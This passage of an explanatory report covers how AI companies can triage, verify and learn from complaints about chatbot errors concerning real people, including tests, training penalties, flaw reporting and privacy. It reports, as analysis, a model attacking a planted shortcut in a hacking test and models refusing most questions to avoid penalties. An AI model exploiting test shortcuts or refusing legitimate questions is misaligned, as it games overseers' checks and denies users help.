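| When the company gets the signal | After the person discovers the error and writes | Within seconds of the answer | Whenever the company runs the check |

If all checks take equally long, checking complaints is the fastest way to find errors about people as long as complaints are correct more often than random answers are wrong. Even if only one complaint in twenty were correct, finding an error would take 26 hours instead of 65. The table leaves out the unpaid time of the complainants, who have done much of the searching. It also leaves out the other uses of ratings and random checks, such as measuring whether answers are helpful or how common errors are.

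Delay is the greatest weakness of complaints as a source of oversight. OpenAI responds in under 72 hours on average, but that is measured from when the request arrives, and the false claim may have been circulating for months by then. Someone who then turns to a regulator faces a much longer wait. By the end of 2025, the Irish regulator had concluded 9,435 (58 per cent) of the cases it received that year.

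### Forms, duplicates and priorities

A good form can collect the false sentence, the chat link and the evidence before the reviewer starts, and set a word limit for everything else. An opening question about who made the error could have redirected many of the complaints that the EDPS had to answer by hand. Forms may also reduce AI-written text. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting rose by a net 13.9 per cent among those written freely and 4.3 per cent among those on standard forms. Part of that difference may be because forms contain less text in which to detect AI.

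A form can also separate complaints about facts from complaints about opinions. The Irish regulator often receives complaints from people who want a doctor's old diagnosis corrected, and explains that the right to correction covers matters of fact. A diagnosis that later proved wrong is still an accurate record of the doctor's opinion at the time. If a chatbot describes a dentist as "controversial", a reviewer can check whether the sources support the word, but no official document can prove or disprove it. Sorting such complaints early keeps them from delaying a complaint about a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

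Grouping duplicates saves the most time when many people complain about the same event. If 400 people complain about a data breach, checking each complaint separately for 30 minutes takes 200 hours. Investigating the breach once and spending two minutes on each person takes about 13 hours plus the investigation. For a chatbot, the software should group complaints by the person and the claim, because grouping by name alone could merge the complaints of two men called Jeffery Battle and repeat the mistake that one of them was complaining about. The company should also count the duplicates, because the count helps it estimate how readily people report errors.

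Staff should handle serious complaints before minor ones that arrived earlier. The Greek authority now ranks cases by their importance and general interest. General interest is a poor criterion for errors about private individuals, because few other people care about those errors. If staff rank complaints and the serious ones fill all their working hours, they never reach the minor ones. Reserving a tenth of their time for the oldest cases would prevent that.

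Fees and limits work faster than any of these measures, but they put the burden on complainants. Schmitz and colleagues expect them to stop most surges but make access less equal, and recommend that governments prepare alternatives such as digital identity checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how a large online archive of research papers restricted each person to two submissions a month. Such a limit helps when a few people submit a great deal, but it would not have helped the EDPS if each of its 2,725 misdirected complaints came from a different person. It also does not limit the length of each request.

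### Using AI to sort complaints

A language model can find the disputed sentence in a ten-page letter, match it with earlier complaints and check an official register in seconds, but letting it decide which complaints to dismiss is riskier.

In the most detailed recent test, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) took complaints about financial companies from a US government database and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, as if the writers differed in age, education, social status and place of residence. The models were told to keep every fact the same. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. The main test used 1,000 complaints that had not been used to design the study.

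| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about payment | 2.6% to 6.3% of the time |
| Largest gap in payment rates between groups of writers | 0.5 percentage points |
| Effect of changing relevant facts, compared with changing style | 49 to 387 times as large |

The systems responded mainly to the facts, as they should. Writing in styles typical of older, better-educated and higher-status people got slightly better results, so a person who uses AI to write a complaint may remove a small disadvantage. But individual results still depended partly on wording. If wording affected decisions on corrections as much, a different style could change the outcome of 2,000 to 4,800 of OpenAI's 76,626 requests.

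Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts by mistake. Two other AI models checked them for changes that could affect the remedy and flagged 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of them. Decisions were still unstable among the rewrites that neither model flagged. Priest also tried converting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This cut one system's education gap by 94 per cent and its status gap by 87 per cent, but it reversed two of another system's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable.

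The study measured consistency rather than correctness. A system that dismissed every complaint would be perfectly consistent. Training a system on past decisions doesn't ensure correctness either. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) uses machine learning to predict which complaints end in a payment, but such predictions can be accurate even if the company's decisions were unfair. A chatbot company that trained its sorting system on its own records might end up with one that refuses complaints from people with common names.

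Another risk is that the model sorting complaints about AI may have learned the same falsehood as the model that made the error. If both associate Brian Hood with the guilty parties in the bribery case, his complaint will look like a convicted man's denial. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an AI judge that lacked the relevant facts often preferred the uncorrected answer. Using another company's model may only partly reduce this risk, since developers train on much of the same web text. Having the model compare the disputed sentence with the complainant's documents is safer than relying on what it learned in training.

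Wrong dismissals are also harder to notice than wrong acceptances. If the system wrongly accepts a complaint, the reviewer who prepares the correction may catch the mistake. If it wrongly dismisses one, nobody at the company looks at it again unless the person appeals. Suppose the system recommends dismissing 40,000 of the 76,626 requests and is wrong about 5 per cent of them. That leaves 2,000 people with a valid complaint and no correction. Checking a random 2,000 of the dismissals for half an hour each would take 1,000 hours and measure the error rate to within one percentage point, but it would find only about 100 of these people. Spending ten minutes on every dismissal would take 6,700 hours, a year's work for fewer than four people, and could find many more.

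Those four people would have to judge the complaints for themselves. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research which found that trust in AI led people to accept its output too readily, and that adding explanations often didn't help. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud accusations that an investigator had handled alongside the automated system were overturned on review. A company can reduce the risk of reviewers deferring to the system by showing them the complaint and the evidence first, and the system's recommendation only after they have recorded a decision.

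## Using complaints to train and test models

Once a company has checked a complaint and confirmed that its model got something wrong about one person, it can use the case to look for the same kind of error in answers about other people, most of whom will never complain.

In the earlier example, a chatbot made 20,000 errors, each about a different person, and the company received 200 correct complaints. Suppose that in 15 per cent of the errors, or 3,000, the chatbot described a victim, witness or whistleblower as an offender. If people report these errors as often as others, 30 of the complaints are about them. Correcting the answers about the 30 people who complained leaves 2,970 people wrongly described. A change to the model that prevents a third of these errors helps 1,000 people, about 990 of whom never complained.

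### From one complaint to a test set

A chatbot might list an accountant who reported her employer for paying bribes among the guilty, as ChatGPT did with Brian Hood. The chatbot's developer can turn her complaint into a wider improvement in six steps.

1. It verifies the complaint. Court records name the defendants, and she is not one of them.
2. It names the type of error. The chatbot had the right person and the right scandal but gave her the wrong role.
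3. It looks for the conditions that produce the error.
4. It writes test questions about other people in similar situations.
5. It changes the system.
6. It tests the new version on cases that nobody used while making the change.

To find the conditions, an engineer changes one part of the question at a time and asks each version several hundred times.

| Question | Answers that call her an offender |
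|---|---|
| Who is she? | 1% |
| What did she do in the bribery case? | 2% |
| Who had a part in the bribery case? | 5% |
| Which people did the court convict in the bribery case? | 24% |

In this invented example, the error mostly appears when the user asks for a list of guilty people, and the model may be filling the list with any name it associates with the case. The engineer can check this by asking the model the same questions about other scandals. If the model also lists other whistleblowers as guilty, the fault is general. If it makes the mistake only with the accountant, it has probably learned one wrong fact, and wider tests will achieve little.

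If the fault is general, the company might collect 100 fraud and bribery cases and pick four people from each: a convicted offender, a whistleblower, a witness or victim, and an official such as the prosecutor. The set needs offenders because otherwise a model could pass by calling everyone a whistleblower. Engineers would use 60 cases while they work on the problem and keep the other 40 for the final test. All the questions about a case should stay in the same part, because otherwise the model could learn who did what in that case and pass without getting better at telling roles apart.

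The 40 held-out cases contain 120 people who did nothing wrong and 40 offenders. The table compares the old model with two possible changes.

| Held-out result | Old model | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offenders called offenders (of 120) | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Non-offenders given the right role (of 120) | 84 | 102 | 20 |
| Offenders correctly identified (of 40) | 36 | 35 | 9 |

Change B has the fewest false accusations, but only because the model now declines most questions. Change A is the real improvement, lowering the rate of false accusations from 15 to 5 per cent. The margin of error on that 10-point drop is about 7.5 points either way, so a test set of this size can show that the change helped, but not by how much.

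OpenAI has built a test from a single failure in this way, though in computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which centred on hard problems from a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then planted a tempting shortcut in the hardest of these problems, one that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Without its usual safeguards and at maximum effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, although OpenAI had not built training exercises to match the test. OpenAI cautions that this does not prove Astra would respect every boundary in other settings. The same caution applies to a model that passes a test on confused roles.

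### Types of error

The right test depends on the type of error. Five types recur in the cases that people have made public.

| Error | Example | Conditions to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused namesakes | Jeffery Battle, merged with a convicted terrorist | A name shared with someone better known | Ask about pairs of people with similar names, with and without their occupations |
| Reversed roles | Brian Hood, the whistleblower named as a culprit | Questions that ask who was guilty | Ask about people with different roles in one case |
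| Invented crimes | Arve Hjalmar Holmen, falsely called a murderer | Little text about the person, or a question that hints at wrongdoing | Ask whether people with no record have faced accusations |
| Outdated facts | A dentist listed at a practice she has left | A change that came after most of the training text | Ask about facts with a known date of change, with search on and off |
| False quotations | Reuben Binns, quoted on robot actors | Requests for an article with expert comment | Ask for quotations and check each against its source |

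The types also need different remedies. A model can use a web search to replace an outdated employer with the current one. A search may find no page refuting an invented crime, so the model has to learn to decline to answer when it has no source. When several people share a name, it is often best for the model to ask which one the user means.

An error can also appear among true details, as the invented murder did in the story about Holmen. A reviewer who filed it only as an invented crime would miss that those details made it more believable. Tests for invented crimes should therefore include people about whom the model can give a few true details, as well as people about whom it can give none.

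The wording of test prompts matters most when testing for false accusations. A model made the false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn when someone asked whether she had ever been accused of rape. A test made up only of requests for biographies could miss that fault.

### Complaints as regression tests

A verified complaint can become a regression test, which is a check that software engineers run on every new version of a program to make sure an old fault has not come back. The test records the question, several rewordings of it, the false claim, the true facts, their source and the date when someone last checked that source.

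The date matters because the facts can change. If prosecutors later charge the accountant over a different matter, a test that requires the answer "no criminal charges" will mark a correct answer as wrong.

A regression test should also check that the model gives the person's correct role, since a test that only looks for the false claim will pass a model that declines to answer. The company should run the test with its filters on to measure what users see. It should then run it again with them off, because a filter that blocks the person's name would hide whether the model itself still makes the error.

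These tests cost little to run, but people still have to review some of the results. If a company adds 200 verified complaints a month, it has 2,400 tests after a year. To be fairly sure of catching an error that appears in 2 per cent of answers, it must ask each question 149 times, which produces 357,600 answers for each new version of the model. Software has to grade them, and if it wrongly flags one correct answer in a thousand, reviewers will have about 358 false alarms to check.

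Passing also means less once the developer has trained on the same cases, because the model may have memorised them. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem when it tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A company could likewise train on complaints from some months and test on complaints from others, as long as no person or event appears in both.

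### Complaints as training data

In training, a complaint can become a preference pair, which is a question with a better and a worse answer. For the accountant, the worse answer lists her among the guilty and the better one explains that she reported the bribes. The developer adds the pair to the data for the scoring model, whose scores steer the chatbot's training. That model gives each answer a score, r, and the probability it assigns to the better answer winning is

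P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_better − r_worse))

Suppose the false answer scores 2 because it is confident and detailed, while the true one scores 1. The probability that the scoring model assigns to the true answer being better is then 27 per cent. Training raises the true answer's score relative to the false one's, and once it is 3 points ahead, the probability is 95 per cent. The two answers should differ only in the disputed fact. If the true answer is also longer or more polite, the scoring model may learn to reward length or politeness.

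A developer can instead deduct points whenever the model makes a claim that a complaint has shown to be false. Used alone, this penalty teaches the model to refuse. Suppose a false answer loses c points, while a true answer and a refusal both earn nothing. If the chance that an answer is false is p, answering earns −pc on average and refusing earns 0. Even a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would therefore score higher by declining every question about a person.

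Rewarding true answers solves this. If a true answer earns b points, answering is worthwhile when

(1 − p)b − pc > 0

which means when p is less than b / (b + c). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 9, the model should answer if the chance of error is below 10 per cent. For a claim that someone committed a crime, a penalty of 99 lowers the limit to 1 per cent. A developer can therefore demand more certainty for accusations than for middle names.

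Results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that choosing the penalty is harder than it appears from the formula. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini does slightly better than the newer model, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses one point, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, but a model that refused every question would beat both with a score of 0. If each wrong answer loses half a point, the newer model scores +9 and beats the model that always refuses. A developer should publish the rates of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, because a single score can hide too many refusals or too many errors.

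OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 not to return private or sensitive information about people, and that an internal evaluation had found this training 98 and 100 per cent effective. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that OpenAI supplied nothing to corroborate those figures. Even if they are right, they measure only how often the models withheld such information, not how often they also refused harmless questions about people. OpenAI now measures both safe answers and unnecessary refusals for dangerous requests, and it could do the same for questions about people.

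The training data also needs true statements about wrongdoing. If every example comes from an accepted complaint, nearly all of them penalize the model for writing something unflattering. The rule "never write anything bad about anyone" fits those examples as well as "never write anything false" does, and the first may be easier to learn.

Complaints that turned out to be wrong are especially useful here. Suppose a man denies having a conviction that the court file confirms. His complaint may read exactly like the accountant's, and only the records show which one is right. If the data consists of 200 accepted complaints, a model can get every case right by dropping whatever accusation is disputed. Adding 200 rejected complaints like his makes that rule right only half the time, so the model has to rely on the facts.

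The company should include only complaints it rejected because the disputed statement was true. If it refused one because the complainant had a common name, it does not know whether the statement was true, and treating that refusal as proof could reward the model for repeating a false accusation.

People rarely complain about errors that flatter them, so examples of these errors have to come from other sources. Random audits can supply some. Without such examples, a model would learn to check accusations carefully but would still make flattering errors, such as inventing awards.

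Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results with users' feedback, which is some reason to be cautious about training on complaints directly. Verified complaints are more reliable than users' remarks, but far fewer. They are probably more useful for choosing what to test than as a large share of the training data.

### What developers measure

OpenAI had no general assessment of how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people, so it referred the Canadian regulators to an outside study that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3 per cent. The study tested models on summarising a document they were given, which is much easier than answering a question about a person from memory. The regulators thought the study had limited relevance.

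OpenAI later tested its models with PersonQA, its set of questions about people. According to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, the hallucination rate was 16 per cent for o1, 33 per cent for its successor o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini. Willison writes in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that the two newer models seemed to benefit greatly from using tools while they reasoned. Models can evidently improve in other abilities without becoming more accurate about people, so developers have to measure that accuracy in every version.

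Accuracy on PersonQA ranged from 15.5 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to 70 per cent for GPT-4.5. Accuracy measures how often a model was right, but it does not separate false answers from refusals, a difference that matters a good deal to the person described.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported tests that ask for longer answers. These are the hallucination rates for GPT-5-Thinking.

| Test | Example | Browsing on | Browsing off |
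|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact Concepts | The relationship between Edison and Tesla | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact Objects | Who is Xochitl Gomez? | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore | A biography of Samuel Oboh | 1.0% | 3.7% |

OpenAI said the model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these tests. FActScore breaks a biography into single statements and checks each one, so a low error rate can still mean many faulty biographies. If errors are independent, a biography with 30 statements has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one error when the error rate is 1.0 per cent, and a 68 per cent chance when it is 3.7 per cent.

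Tests like these also provide little evidence about how models describe private individuals. They cover people notable enough for a grader to find the facts, and the model usually had plenty of text about such people to learn from. For a little-known person, the right reply is often that the model has no reliable information. A test should therefore reward that reply and count every invented detail. Volunteers could provide the facts, as they did in Staufer and Morehouse's study.

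In September 2026 OpenAI described a test that is closer to learning from complaints. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, removes details that identify the user, and has the new model answer. It then measures how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list only this test under hallucinations.

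This is better than a fixed set of questions about celebrities, because the cases come from real use. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, since it chose difficult cases. Choosing cases where an older model failed can also favour the new model. Suppose two models each get 1,000 of 50,000 questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. On a test built from the old model's 1,000 errors, the new one will fail only about 20 times, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI took its cases from users of "prior models", so this could explain part of Astra's advantage if many of those users had been using GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding errors that users found in the new model would make later comparisons fairer.

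The test also covers only errors that users noticed, and users seldom notice a false statement about a stranger. Verified complaints from affected people would add errors that users miss. OpenAI would then need to report results for questions about people separately, since a model could improve on history and science while still making as many errors about private individuals.

### Flaw reports and FLARE-AI

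A complaint to one company helps only that company, although other models may have the same fault. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper, with 34 authors, that proposes a way to share such reports. Longpre and Appel focus mainly on outside researchers who test models. Many of these researchers don't report the faults they find, or tell only one developer, because the company's terms may forbid their tests and no system exists for sharing the results.

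Under the plan, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, pay rewards for reported flaws, and accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the companies and public bodies it concerns, and eventually release it to the public. Researchers would use a standard form, some parts of which would suit the accountant better than others.

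| Content of the flaw report | What the accountant could supply |
|---|---|
| System | The product's name, but probably not its version |
| Time of the output | Only if a user kept the chat |
| Description of the flaw | A precise account of the false claim |
| How to reproduce it | Only if the user gives her the prompt |
| Policy that the flaw breaks | Little, unless someone helps her |
| How often the bad output appears | Little, because measuring it can take hundreds of queries |

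The company could fill in everything except the description and the user's prompt. It most needs the accountant to provide proof of the true facts, which is not among the contents Longpre and Appel list. They also want researchers to be able to report anonymously, which protects anyone who fears a lawsuit, but the accountant has to give her name so that the company can check that the answer is about her.

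In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into a working tool after studying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that people often did not know what to report or where, and that organisations rarely passed reports on. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that a researcher could need a day or more to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw.

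FLARE-AI accepts reports from anyone about any general-purpose AI system. The form works as follows.

1. Opening questions sort the report, so the person does not have to know whether to call the problem a vulnerability or an incident. They also ask about sexual images of children, and direct people who have found such material to the authorities instead of accepting it.
2. The person completes six required fields. There are up to 30 optional ones, but the form shows only those that fit the case.
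3. The tool suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents, and the person chooses among them.
4. It produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

Zhu and colleagues released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. At first it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them, and for the rest it produced a file and a list of addresses.

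For the accountant, the short form and the sorting are improvements on an email address and a list of legal rights. But Zhu and colleagues name developers, security researchers, coordinators, child safety experts and operators of incident databases as shaping the tool, and don't list people whom an AI has described falsely. These people should be included because they may want their reports routed differently. Someone who finds a new jailbreak wants every developer to hear of it, while the accountant may not want a dozen organisations and a public database to receive a document linking her name with bribery.

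The tool could serve her better by splitting her report in two. One part, with her name and evidence, would go only to the company whose chatbot made the claim. The other would describe the error as "whistleblower named as offender when the user asks who was guilty" and could go to everyone. Other developers don't need her name to test whether their own models confuse people's roles.

A flaw report may also fail to trigger the legal deadline for responding to a correction request, because the company could treat it as technical information. The form could solve this by asking the person reporting whether she wants the answer about her corrected and, if she does, sending the company a formal request.

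### Keeping the data complained of

Using complaints to train and test models raises a serious privacy objection, because someone who asked for erasure could reasonably feel that the company had done the opposite. The accountant asked the company to stop connecting her with a crime. If it turns her complaint into a test, it keeps her name, the false accusation and perhaps her documents for years, and shows them to engineers and contractors. If it uses the complaint in training, the accusation becomes part of the next model's training data.

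One reply is that the company has to keep some information anyway. A filter needs a record of the false claim and the person to block it, and the company needs a test to find out whether the next model repeats it. This justifies keeping a short entry in a protected list, but not copying her whole letter into a training set.

Removing her name is one compromise, but it makes the record less useful. If a record says only that an unnamed person did not take bribes, the company can't use it to check what the model generates about her. Replacing her name with a coded version has the same drawback, because an engineer can't use the code to ask the model about her.

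The more thoroughly a company removes personal information from its training data, the fewer of its errors about people it can learn from. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI separated the chats it used for training from users' accounts, ran a filter to remove certain identifiers, and told reviewers to leave out anything that might contain personal information. The Canadian regulators found that the filter still let through opinions and characteristics, including those of people other than the user. OpenAI has since built a tool that masks more. Collecting complaints separately, and using them with permission, would let a company learn from its errors about people without relaxing the filter for everyone.

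The company can make most of the wider improvement without using the accountant's name. Her case shows what kind of error to look for, and the test questions can be about other people. But those people have privacy rights too, and a list of 400 people with their roles in criminal cases is itself sensitive. European law restricts the use of data about criminal convictions. Using old cases reduces the problem because the GDPR does not protect the dead, but models may be unusually accurate about famous old scandals.

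Tests that use invented people don't harm anyone's privacy. An engineer can write a short news report about a fictional whistleblower, give it to the model and ask who was guilty. This tests whether the model confuses roles in a text it has just received, as it might when summarising search results, but it can't test what the model learned about real people in training. A company therefore also needs some real cases, and it should ask complainants for permission to use theirs. It should keep this request separate from the correction, so that nobody has to agree in order to get a false accusation removed.

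If few people agree, the company should prioritize using their cases for testing over training. If the accountant changes her mind, an engineer can delete her case from a test set in minutes, but there is no comparably simple way to remove a training example's influence from a finished model.
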